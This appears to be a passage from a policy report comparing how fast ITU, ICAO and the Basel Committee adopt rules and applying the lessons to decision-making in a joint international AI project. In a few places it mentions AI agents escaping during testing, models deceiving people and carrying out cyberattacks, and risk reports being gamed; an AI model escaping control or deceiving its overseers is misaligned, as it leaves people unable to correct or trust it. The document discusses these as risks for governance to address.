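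If conferences are four years apart, a need that arises at a random time comes, on average, two years before the next one. A decision often takes longer, because governments settle most of a conference's agenda at the previous one. Governments may therefore take almost eight years to decide on a new subject that comes up soon after a conference.

Radio users can usually tolerate this pace. A satellite may operate for 15 years or more, and its owner needs to know that its frequencies will remain available. Governments also need time to test whether a new service would interfere with existing ones in neighbouring countries. Stability matters for similar reasons when choosing a data centre site for an AI project, but not when choosing a test for a model that a company may replace in two months.

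### How ICAO's standards take effect

ICAO can make rules binding on most countries without each of them ratifying every change. It reports that it maintains more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in 19 annexes to its founding treaty, the 1944 Chicago Convention, and in six related documents. Article 37 of the treaty gives ICAO the power to adopt and amend them.

An expert group drafts a change, and ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, a body of technical specialists, reviews it. States and industry then comment, and the Commission sends a final version to ICAO's Council with an assessment of its effects, according to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*. The process usually takes about two years from first proposal to adoption. ICAO can shorten or lengthen this depending on the proposal's nature and priority, according to ICAO's *How long does it take for States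 to develop and agree*.

The Council adopts the change by a two-thirds vote, and the remaining steps follow a fixed timetable, as ICAO sets out:

| Step | Usual timing |
|---|---|
| ICAO sends states the adopted text | Within two weeks of adoption |
| States can register disapproval | For three months |
| The amendment becomes effective, unless a majority disapproves | About four months after adoption |
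| States notify ICAO of differences | By one month before the amendment applies |
| The amendment applies | About eight months after adoption |

ICAO uses tacit acceptance, a rule under which an amendment binds states that do not object in time. To stop an amendment, 97 of ICAO's 193 members would have to disapprove within three months. That has never happened in more than 70 years, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The record suggests that ICAO's experts and Council rarely adopt anything that most governments strongly oppose, but it also reflects how hard it would be to organize 97 governments in that time.

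A government that cannot or will not follow a standard can take the easier step of filing a difference, a notice that its national rules depart from the standard. Other countries and their airlines then know what to expect in that country, and the standard still applies everywhere else.

A 2017 amendment on pilot licences followed ICAO's ordinary timetable. Some groups of countries automatically recognized one another's licences, and ICAO's staff proposed changing its rules to match. The Council considered the amendment early in the year, and it was due to take effect in July and apply from November 9, according to Poland's Civil Aviation Authority's *Report on ICAO Council 210th session*. ICAO's first standard for aircraft carbon dioxide emissions also took effect in July 2017 and applied from January 1, 2018, though particular kinds of aircraft had separate dates, according to Payload Asia.

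Adding the usual two years to the eight months gives 32 months from proposal to application. ICAO also finds it hard to correct a misjudged application date. In a paper for ICAO's 2022 Assembly, the United States pointed out that changing a published date takes another amendment.

### Aircraft tracking after MH370

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014, and searchers did not know where in the Indian Ocean to look. ICAO responded with a standard that requires airlines to record the position of large passenger aircraft over oceans at least every 15 minutes.

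| Date | Step | Months since the disappearance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | A safety conference of ICAO's members recommends the standard | 11 |
| November 2015 | The Council adopts it | 20 |
| November 2018 | The standard applies | 56 |

ICAO adopted its aircraft-tracking standard nine months after the conference, a process that usually takes two years. It then gave airlines three years to set up their tracking systems before the standard applied, compared with the usual eight months. Public pressure and agreement among governments sped up adoption but did little to speed up implementation. In a joint AI project, experts might likewise approve a new security requirement within weeks, but engineers might need a year to rebuild a data centre to meet it.

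ICAO had an earlier warning in 2009, when Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic. Searchers took almost two years to find the wreckage. ICAO adopted the tracking standard more than six years after that crash. The Council has since completed a wider system for tracking aircraft and locating those in distress, which ICAO developed in response to both losses, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

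### The Basel standard on cryptoassets

The Basel Committee writes global standards for how much capital banks must hold against possible losses. Its decisions have no legal force, so it relies on its members to put the standards into national law or regulation. It seeks endorsement for major decisions from a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision.

In December 2019 the Basel Committee published a discussion paper on cryptoassets, such as Bitcoin and stablecoins (cryptoassets designed to hold a steady value, usually against the dollar). It opened a formal consultation 18 months later with *Prudential treatment of cryptoasset exposures* (Basel Committee, 2021). The Committee gave the public three months to comment and expected to need more than one consultation because the market was changing quickly.

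| Date | Step | Months since the discussion paper |
|---|---|---|
| June 10, 2021 | First consultation | 18 |
| June 2022 | Second consultation | 30 |
| December 16, 2022 | Final standard, due to apply by January 1, 2025 | 36 |
| December 2023 | Consultation on revisions | 48 |
| May 13, 2024 | Governors postpone the standard to January 1, 2026 | 53 |
| July 17, 2024 | The Committee publishes the revisions | 55 |
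| November 19, 2025 | The Committee decides to expedite a review of parts of the standard | 71 |
| November 19, 2026 | The review continues | 83 |

The dates of the second consultation and the final standard come from Mondaq's *BCBS Standard on Prudential Treatment of Cryptoasset Exposures* and the Basel Committee's *Prudential treatment of cryptoasset exposures* (2022).

The Committee divided cryptoassets into two groups. The riskier group, which includes Bitcoin and most stablecoins, carries a risk weight of up to 1,250%, as Caixin Global's *Singapore Delays Adoption of Global Standard on Bank Crypto Exposure* (2025) reports. A risk weight determines how much capital a bank needs:

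capital = value of the asset × risk weight × minimum capital ratio

With the basic minimum ratio of 8%, a bank that holds $100 of Bitcoin needs 100 × 12.5 × 0.08 = $100 of capital, compared with $8 for an ordinary $100 loan with a risk weight of 100%. Banks largely took this requirement as a signal to avoid crypto, according to senior finance executives cited in Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Surge Prompts Review of New Global Bank Crypto Rules* (2025).

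The Basel Committee's governors and heads of supervision postponed the cryptoasset standard in 2024 so that all members could apply it in full and at the same time (*Governors and Heads of Supervision reiterate commitment to Basel III implementation*, 2024). The Committee's *Cryptoasset standard amendments* (2024) clarified, among other points, which stablecoins qualify for lighter treatment.

The members still disagreed after the extra year. Bloomberg describes a "US-led pushback" that came as stablecoins grew and the White House embraced the industry. The United States and the United Kingdom said they would not implement the rules as written, and the European Union has applied them only in part, according to PostTrade 360's *Global bank regulators to rethink crypto capital rules*. The Committee's chair, Erik Thedéen, admitted that stablecoins were "not the focal point" when the Committee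 wrote the rules in 2022 (Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Boom Might Spur Review of Rules, Basel Chair Says* (2025)). In November 2025 he called for a different approach, according to PYMNTS's *Basel Chair Calls for New Crypto Rules for Banks*.

The Basel Committee then agreed to expedite its review (Basel Committee, 2025). The governors endorsed this decision in March 2026 (Basel Committee, *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III*, 2026), and the Committee reported progress in February and May. In September it expected to give an update by the end of the year (Mondaq, *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up*, 2026). It was still working on the review at its November meeting, a year after agreeing to expedite it (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up*, 2026).

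### Why non-binding rules are easier to agree on

Governments give up less when they accept a non-binding standard. Their parliaments do not have to ratify it, and a supervisor who dislikes one provision can let the text pass in the hope of changing it at home. The Basel Committee finished its cryptoasset standard 18 months after the first consultation, even though its members had many reasons to disagree about crypto.

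The advantage in speed is smaller than this suggests. The standard took three years from the discussion paper, longer than ICAO usually needs for a rule that binds states unless they file a difference. Some of the disagreement also resurfaced later at the national level. In 2022 the governors and heads of supervision, including those from the United States and the United Kingdom, endorsed a text that those two countries later declined to apply. If the standard had been a treaty obligation, changing course would have been harder, but the two countries might never have agreed to it.

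Once adopted, an ICAO standard applies to every country that stays silent, whereas a Basel standard applies in a country only after that country's authorities adopt it.

| | Who approves | Does silence count as consent? | Time to adoption | Time from adoption to application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU, fast process | Study group and members who comment | Yes | As little as 10 weeks after consent | Voluntary, with no fixed date |
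| ITU, traditional process | Study group, after consulting states | No | About nine months in the late 1990s | Voluntary, with no fixed date |
| ITU, Radio Regulations | Conference of member states | No | Conferences every three to four years | About a year for most changes in 2023 |
| ICAO, usual case | Council, by two thirds | Yes, unless a majority disapproves | About two years | About eight months |
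| ICAO, aircraft tracking | Council, by two thirds | Yes, unless a majority disapproves | Nine months after the recommendation | Three years |
| Basel cryptoasset standard | Committee, with the governors' endorsement | No | 18 months after the first consultation | Planned for two years, then three; incomplete |

The adoption times are counted from different stages of the process, so they give only a rough ranking of the three bodies. For example, ICAO's two years include drafting, which ITU's ten weeks leave out.

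### Principles in the treaty, limits in annexes

An ordinary change to an ICAO annex takes less than three years, but changing the Chicago Convention itself can take much longer. In May 1984, after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, ICAO's members agreed to add an article to the Convention against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. Few governments would openly oppose that principle, yet the article took effect more than 14 years later, in October 1998, when enough countries had ratified it.

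The founders of a joint AI project could divide their rules in the same way. They would put the purposes and principles, which should rarely change, in the treaty, and leave figures and test methods to annexes that experts can amend.

| Subject | Principle in the treaty | Changeable limit in an annex |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The project stops a run if it cannot control the model's dangerous abilities | Tests and scores that count as a warning |
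| Oversight | Larger runs need stricter oversight | Amount of computation at which each level of oversight begins |
| Security | The project protects model weights from theft | Encryption methods and the time between inspections |
| Chip purchases | The executive may buy within an approved budget | Maximum price relative to the market |

If governments had signed a treaty in 2019 limiting training to ten times the computation used for GPT-2, GPT-4 would have exceeded the limit a thousandfold four years later, according to Belfield's figures. Members would have had to ratify a new limit or ignore the old one.

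A ten-week process would have kept up better with recent tests. In the earlier example of a pause triggered by a 24-hour time horizon, METR's test would have become unreliable a little over two months before the trigger was due. Ten weeks would have been just long enough to approve a replacement if experts had the new test almost ready when the old one failed.

The founders would also have to decide how to count objections. If each of the nine founders Forethought proposes had one vote, five could reject an annex change. If votes were weighted by equity instead, the United States, with 52%, could decide the outcome alone, so other members' objections would matter little.

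Some figures are also too important to leave to specialists. The 1,250% risk weight, a technical figure, effectively decided whether banks would hold Bitcoin. A limit on computation could similarly decide which countries or companies may build the most advanced models. The treaty could therefore let experts move each limit within a set range and require a council vote for any change beyond it. Members could also let experts' proposals to tighten a safety limit take effect unless members object by a deadline, but require a vote to loosen one, so that a missed deadline could not make the project less safe.

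### Slow national implementation

Amending rules quickly is of little use if members do not apply them. Members have been slow to apply Basel III, the main set of bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The Committee finished most of the remaining parts in December 2017 and expected countries to begin applying them in January 2023. Transitional arrangements run until January 2028, according to the Basel Committee's *Basel III liquidity indicators increase slightly* (2026). By March 2026, more than eight years after the Committee finished, about 75% of members had applied the standards or were about to.

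Countries may also wait for one another. Hong Kong's monetary authority was among the early movers on the cryptoasset standard. HKMA's *Cryptoasset Exposures* (2024) set a deadline of May 6, 2024, for comments on Hong Kong's rules, a week before the governors postponed the standard. Singapore also consulted its banks, then delayed its rules until at least 2027. Respondents had warned that business could shift to countries with looser rules if Singapore moved first, according to Fintech News Singapore.

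The executive could apply rules about the project's own staff and data centres directly, which would avoid most of this delay. Rules about companies in member countries, such as Forethought's proposed ban on frontier training outside the project, would still be delayed because each government would need its own legal powers to enforce them. Companies could move training to whichever country was slowest to adopt the rules. Before the project starts, members could reduce this risk by passing laws that automatically adopt later versions of the annex. Parliaments may resist approving limits that nobody has written yet.

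ICAO's system of filing differences would work less well for AI than for aviation. A pilot can prepare for unusual rules in one country's airspace, but a member that files a difference on dangerous AI training could create a risk for all the others. A government that doesn't respond by ICAO's deadline also counts as accepting the standard, whether or not it has changed its own rules, so a joint AI project would need inspections to check whether members were complying.

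### Industry in technical committees

Companies take part in all three processes. At ITU, they sit in the study groups. According to ITU, even associates, which have fewer rights than full members, can comment during the last call. Companies know how the equipment works and often have to build what the standard requires. They can also use their access to delay or weaken a rule that would cost them money.

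The Basel Committee's cryptoasset standard gives mixed evidence of banks' influence. Linklaters' *Basel Committee finalises global standard on prudential treatment of cryptoassets* reports that, after the second consultation, the Committee made concessions on an extra capital charge for the technology behind some cryptoassets. But Federal Financial Analytics' *Bank Crypto Safety-and-Soundness Standards* (2023) describes the final text as stricter overall than the drafts that banks had complained about, and attributes this to the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX and other failures in 2022. These accounts can both be right, since the Committee may have relaxed one provision while tightening others.

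In 2025 trade groups asked the Committee to pause and revise the standard, calling its treatment of cryptoassets "excessively conservative", according to Investment Executive's *Basel Committee to accelerate crypto review*. The Committee expedited its review later that year, and companies continued to lobby during it. In April 2026, for example, the World Federation of Exchanges, which represents stock exchanges, wrote to the Committee in support of recording ordinary assets on blockchains (*WFE Position on the Targeted Review of the Committee's Prudential Standard* (2026)). This sequence does not prove that the industry caused the review, because the American and British governments had also turned against the rules and stablecoins had grown.

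A joint AI project would depend even more on companies, because many of the people who can design a good test for a frontier model work for frontier developers. Excluding them could leave the project's annexes with tests that any competent developer knows are useless, but if they could vote, they might raise a threshold just as their employer's model approached it. The project could let company experts comment but not vote, publish their comments, and allow only one extra fixed-length review, like the ITU's three-week one. It would also need enough specialists of its own to judge whether a company's objection was sound.

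## Which decisions a joint AI project would face and how fast each must be taken

A joint AI project would have to contain a break-in within hours, but could take most of a year to choose the site of a data centre. Members can choose a suitable procedure for each decision once they know roughly how long they have to make it. The pace of AI development sets many of these time limits. The others are matters of judgment, and founders could reasonably make them longer or shorter.

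### How long each decision can wait

OpenAI allows about an hour between the detection of a critical alert and a pause. By a rough calculation, the time available to stop a theft of model weights is similar. If the weights fill one terabyte and an intruder can send out one gigabit a second (both figures are invented), copying the weights takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes, or 13 minutes on a connection ten times as fast. Cutting off a user who is attacking others with the model is about as urgent, though the harm done in each hour depends on the attack.

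The decision to pause training can usually wait a little longer, because staff first need to find out whether a warning is real. Abecassis and colleagues put the cost of the leading training run of 2025 at $480 million. Spread over 8.6 months, the longest a run can economically last, that is about $1.8 million a day. The $6.6 billion run they project for 2028 would cost about $25 million a day over the same period. A project could afford to pause for a few days in either case. Allowing days to order the pause is a judgment call, since nobody can say beforehand how much a model will learn in a given week.

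A joint project would have only weeks to decide whether to release a model. The lead on Epoch's index has recently lasted a median of seven weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic each release a flagship model about every 67 days. If a council meets twice a year and requires papers six weeks ahead, a proposal waits 19 weeks on average for a decision. The best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months, or 17 weeks. A model that matched the frontier when staff finished it and then waited 19 weeks for approval would therefore come out slightly behind models that anyone could download.

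How long a joint project can wait to start a training run depends on whether it already has its chips. If it does not, approval three months after the best date reduces the result by only about 8%. Once the chips are in place, the decision is urgent, because a $3 billion cluster that stays at the frontier for 3.9 years loses about $2 million in value each day it stands idle, or about $280 million over 19 weeks. The project can wait months to order new chips unless a supplier's offer expires sooner.

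Decisions about moving compute between research teams have no natural deadline, and some governments have chosen to leave them to researchers. On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, a consortium of these countries will pool public computing time and own a non-profit laboratory, which will choose projects and divide the computing time among them.

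Members who need a very large data centre within three years have at most a year to agree on its site and power supply. Admitting a member can take longer, because it may depend on disputes unrelated to AI. After the EU announced plans for a "CERN for AI" in February 2025, an expert quoted in Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* said Switzerland's place would depend largely on repairing its relations with the EU. Their talks on a framework agreement had broken down in 2021.

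### The decisions compared

An asterisk marks windows that rest mainly on judgment.

| Decision | Window | Reversible? | Cost of delay | Decider and procedure | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain a break-in or an escaped AI agent | Hours | Yes | Theft or damage that nobody can undo | Security chief, using actions approved in advance | Space Station debris rules |
| Cut off a user | Hours* | Yes | Continued misuse | Staff on duty, with a review within days | Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 |
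| Pause a training run | Days* | Yes | Further training of a possibly dangerous model | Executive director alone | OpenAI's pause in September 2026 |
| Notify members | Days* | No | Members cannot prepare or help | Executive director, by a fixed deadline | WHO's 24-hour rule for states |
| Release a model as an online service | Weeks | Partly, since staff can withdraw it but not undo harm | The model falls behind its competitors | Executive director under standing criteria, with a short veto period | The 24-hour veto over the Banco Popular sale |
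| Change safeguards or access rules | Weeks* | Yes | Known flaws stay open | Technical panel, unless members object | ITU's fast approval process |
| Start a training run | Months, or weeks once the chips are in place | Yes, but the money is gone | Idle chips | Council, at a scheduled meeting | OpenAI's conditions for restarting its largest run |
| Order chips | Months | Partly, through cancellation or resale | Lost offers and a shorter useful life | Executive director, up to a pre-approved ceiling | Jamaica's disaster credit lines |
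| Reallocate compute | Months* | Yes | Slower research | Head of research | EFAI's planned laboratory |
| Choose sites and power | Up to a year | Hardly | Late opening | Council and host government | EuroHPC's gigafactories |
| Set the budget | One to seven years | At the next budget | Work stops or cannot grow | Council and national parliaments | The EU's long-term budget |
| Admit members | Years* | With difficulty | Money and support arrive later | Council, then national approval | Switzerland's relations with the EU |
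| Release model weights | No deadline* | No | Outsiders wait longer | Council, by a special majority | None |

Most of the urgent decisions are easy to reverse, so members can safely let one person make them. Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, but members can take as long as they like to decide. Releasing a model as an online service is the hardest case, because it is urgent, only partly reversible, and likely to divide the members.

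### Forethought's voting rule and repeated releases

Forethought treats every deployment as a major decision. Under its main proposal, a major decision needs two thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. If the project released models as often as OpenAI and Anthropic do, it would need this majority more than five times a year. A council that met twice a year would have two or three models waiting at each meeting.

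The two-thirds vote is harder to win than the support of six founders. Suppose the United States supports a release, and each of the other eight founders independently supports it with a probability of 80%. The chance that at least five of the eight agree is about 94%, so the project would usually get its six founders. But if every share carries a vote, the founders together barely reach two-thirds. If the eight hold equal shares and no later members vote in favor, all eight would have to agree, and the chance of that is only 17%.

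The rule works very differently if many shares carry no vote. Let V be the percentage of the equity that does. The United States reaches two thirds by itself if

52 / V ≥ 2/3, which means V ≤ 78

Shares held by companies carry no vote. If companies bought the whole 23% on offer to later investors, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the United States would have 67.5% of the votes. It could then release models and make every other major decision alone, because the draft treaty leaves out the separate count of founders. The project would decide faster, but the other members would lose the protection that the special majority was meant to give them. Forethought probably did not intend this, since it gives the American voting share as 52%. The founders could prevent it by keeping the separate count.

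### Whether standing criteria would help

Members could vote on the conditions for release instead of on each model. The draft treaty already calls for a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that ties safeguards to a model's abilities, and requires a special majority to adopt it. But the draft also lists the timing of each deployment as a major decision, so members would still have to vote on each one. To avoid those votes, the founders would have to let staff release any model that met the policy.

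The project could then handle releases like this (the times are illustrative):

| Case | Procedure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities stay within limits that members have approved | Outside testers certify it, and staff release it unless members object | About 10 days |
| The model passes a capability threshold for the first time | Members vote at an extraordinary session | 3 to 4 weeks |
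| The project wants to publish the weights | Members vote at a regular meeting | Months |

Most new models would probably fall in the first row, because each new top model on Epoch's index scores only a few points above the last. If members also revised the criteria once a year, they might vote on releases two or three times a year instead of five.

The criteria would be hard to write. Amodei wants a qualified agency to set capability thresholds, but he proposes no values for them in his essay, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Pachocki did not say what the first limit on perplexity should be either, according to Rosario (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Members could spend a long time negotiating figures, but they could at least do so without delaying a model while the data centre was under construction.

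A developer might also meet the criteria on paper without making its model safe. The blog post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, argues that companies could game required risk reports and that tests and audits may lack enforcement power. It also says that AI companies have not given outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. A joint project would have more control than a regulator, since its members would own the computers and could make testers' access a condition of the development contract. The testers would still need the power to withhold a certificate.

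Criteria would not settle political disagreements, such as whether foreign companies should get a powerful model. For these, members could adopt a voting rule from Intelsat, on which Forethought models its project. Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, explains that the United States held about 60% of the votes under the first agreements but needed another 12.5% for important decisions. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share needed fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, enough to pass such a decision with the United States, so the European members could delay it but not block it forever.

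Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously, so it is unclear how much time they saved by lowering the required majority after sixty days. A sixty-day wait would be acceptable for a chip order, but it is longer than the median lead of a frontier model. A shorter wait would suit releases better, but supporters of a release could simply hold out until they needed fewer votes. Members could let the required majority fall for decisions on money and contracts, and keep the full majority for any model that passes a new safety threshold.

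### One project from site choice to release

Suppose a project takes two years to build a data centre, 37 weeks to train a model and four weeks to test and release it. That is 145 weeks of work. Along the way, eight needs arise that the original plan did not cover:

1. The grid operator offers less power than it promised, so the project needs a second site.
2. The price of power rises above the approved limit.
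3. A manufacturer releases a better chip than the one in the contract.
4. The chips cost more than the budget allows.
5. Small experiments suggest a different plan for the training run.
6. Staff pause the run after a security breach and need permission to resume.
7. A safety test no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones.
8. The finished model passes a capability threshold, and members have to decide who may use it.

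If eight unforeseen needs arise and all work stops for 19 weeks each time while the council decides, the project spends 8 × 19 = 152 weeks waiting. It would then take 297 weeks, or 5.7 years, more than half of it spent waiting. If only two unforeseen needs arise, the wait is 38 weeks and the project takes three and a half years.

At the recent rate of progress, the frontier would advance about 41 points on Epoch's index in 152 weeks, twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

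The figure of 152 weeks is an average. Each of the eight waits can last from 6 to 32 weeks, so the total could be anywhere from 48 to 256 weeks. The calculation assumes that the need for each decision arises at a random time. If each decision immediately raises the next question, every question after the first waits the full 26 weeks between meetings, and the average total is 19 + 7 × 26 = 201 weeks.

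More often, the waits would overlap. The council could settle the second site and the power price at one meeting, and the new test and the model's users at another. It could decide both chip questions during construction without delaying the project. That leaves four waits, totalling 76 weeks.

Staff can also foresee some of these decisions. They know roughly when training will start, so they can submit the training plan in time for a regular meeting. They can prepare a new safety test during the run. The project would then have to wait for the council only on the site, the restart and the finished model. If the council held an extraordinary session within two weeks for each, the three waits would total at most six weeks.

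| Assumption | Weeks of waiting | Length of the project in weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Each of eight decisions raises the next | 201 | 346 |
| Eight decisions in sequence, at random times | 152 | 297 |
| Some decisions share a meeting or overlap with construction | 76 | 221 |
| Staff also schedule the foreseeable decisions | 57 | 202 |
| Two decisions in sequence, at random times | 38 | 183 |
| Eight needs, with extraordinary sessions for the three that remain | 6 | 151 |

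Better planning and shared meetings account for 95 of the 146 weeks saved between the second row and the last. Extraordinary sessions account for the other 51, but this saving is less certain because governments may not be ready to agree. If they put off one of the three decisions by 19 weeks, the total wait rises from 6 weeks to 25. These totals cover only the wait for a meeting, not the other parts of decision latency.

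Members take 19 weeks to approve either a second site or a restart, but the wait for a restart is more wasteful. A full cluster may stand idle during that wait, whereas the project has few staff and no chips while it waits for a second site. If the members can speed up only one decision, they should choose the restart.

### Delay as a safeguard

Slow councils might seem to be an advantage, because many people who build frontier models want more time. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand and control the models. They wrote that industry, governments and society "may need the option to buy time" (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi). They added that competition discourages any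 company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly.

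But the letter and the essay ask for a delay that people choose and use, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next training run. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and said it had fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Smaller research projects continued. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

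A council that cannot decide delays safety measures along with its other decisions, including new tests, better security and orders to stop. If a training run continues unless the council stops it, a 19-week wait lets about half of an 8.6-month run go ahead. Meanwhile, the staff have no instructions to use the time for safety work, and rivals continue as before.

A slow council also uses up time that the project might need later. Amodei puts Chinese models six to 12 months behind American ones. A joint project that matched the leading American companies could use that lead for careful testing, but two unforeseen decisions that waited 19 weeks each would use up almost nine months without making anything safer. Forethought wants its project to fund training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it is far enough ahead to go slowly at crucial points. A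 larger lead would also make each wait matter less.

Rules that make haste impossible still have some value, because people who choose a pause can also choose to end it early, and the pressure to do so is greatest when the stakes are highest. According to Diario TI, Anthropic describes its current measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his essay. A treaty that required several governments' consent would be much harder to set aside.

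Founders can get this protection without a slow council by writing into the treaty a minimum wait before a new model helps build its successor. Everyone knows the length of the wait in advance, and safety work can continue during it. A joint project could adopt Anthropic's 14-day wait with little disadvantage, even if other developers did not. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days, which is longer than the seven weeks a leading model typically stays ahead, so members would probably want other developers to accept that wait too. OpenAI has made a similar argument, citing the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

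Governments would have to make such rules faster than they usually do. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. In his September essay, he proposes that companies set voluntary standards in the meantime because "passing laws can take time" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He sees no contradiction in asking for slower AI development and faster institutions, and a joint project would need both.

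### Separate procedures for stopping and proceeding

Members should need fewer votes to stop than to proceed, because they can correct a mistaken stop but not a mistaken release. How much lower the threshold for stopping should be depends on how often governments raise false alarms.

Suppose the project faces one false alarm and one real danger. Each of the nine founders has a 5% chance of believing the false alarm and a 50% chance of recognizing the real danger, and they judge independently.

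| Founders needed for a stop | Chance of stopping for the false alarm | Chance of stopping for the real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One | 37% | 99.8% |
| Two | 7% | 98% |
| Six | Almost zero | 25% |

Requiring two founders to agree to a stop prevents most false stops and still catches nearly every real danger. Requiring six, the number Forethought requires for major decisions, would miss three out of four real dangers. Real governments share intelligence and influence one another, so they would often make the same mistakes, and the difference between requiring one founder and requiring two would be smaller than the table shows.

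Forethought's list of major decisions does not include pausing a run, so a simple majority would be enough to order a pause. The United States could therefore order one alone, but the other eight founders could not, even if they all agreed. They would have to rely on the kill switches, and the proposal does not settle the rules for those. A treaty could let any two founders, or the executive director, pause a run for a limited time.

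Members could also stop one activity and let others continue. Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic postponed the general release of some models and restricted internal use of another. Withholding a release protects the public from misuse, but it does little against a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's agents did. Staff therefore also need the power to stop training and internal use.

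Governments have begun to endorse such powers without saying how they would work. In September 2026, 22 leaders called for a possible UN institution that would, among other tasks, bring governments together when models cross defined capability thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Australia, Canada and Germany, three of the nine founders Forethought proposes, signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. In November, seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised in Paris to provide ways to interrupt their models. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

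A meeting of governments takes days to arrange, so the project should stop first and convene its members afterward. If they could not agree whether to proceed, the treaty's default for that kind of halt would apply.

### A project that follows the frontier at a distance

Members might decide not to compete for the lead and aim to stay about a year behind it. Some windows would then be much longer. The ones in this table are judgments:

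| Decision | At the frontier | About a year behind |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a break-in | Hours | Hours |
| Pause a training run | Days | Days |
| Release a model as an online service | Weeks | Months |
| Start a training run with chips in place | Weeks | Weeks |
| Order chips | Months | Half a year or more |
| Choose sites and power | Up to a year | A year or more, for smaller sites |

Release decisions would benefit most from a planned lag behind companies. Companies would already have released models of similar ability, so members would know which safeguards had failed and could write better criteria. A council with regular meetings could then approve many of the releases in time. But any wait for approval would add to the lag. A project that planned to be 12 months behind would be more than 16 months behind if each release waited 19 weeks.

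Security would remain urgent. If the project were more than four months behind the frontier, anyone could probably already download an equally capable model, so the theft of its model's weights would do less damage. But an intruder could still steal users' data or take over the computers, and an AI agent doesn't have to be the most capable to attack someone else's network. Idle chips would also cost just as much per day.

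EFAI shows what governments may build if they do not try to match the leading companies. Its laboratory will study models of the physical world and other methods beyond today's large language models, and should start work in 2027, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*. The seven countries are considering a contribution of 100 million hours of chip time a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running continuously. Stargate's Abilene site, as it was in April 2026, could have supplied that many hours in a little over eight days, if the chips were comparable to Nvidia's H100. At this scale, the laboratory has little reason to hurry its releases, and its member states can concentrate on the yearly supply of computing time.

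The main risk of following at a distance is that a one-year lag may come to mean a larger gap in capability. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because models increasingly help to build their successors. Pachocki expects that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027. If they are right, a project that stayed 12 months behind would fall further behind in capability every year. Its members might then depend on foreign companies to defend them against attacks by the newest models, the kind of dependence many of them would have joined the project to avoid.
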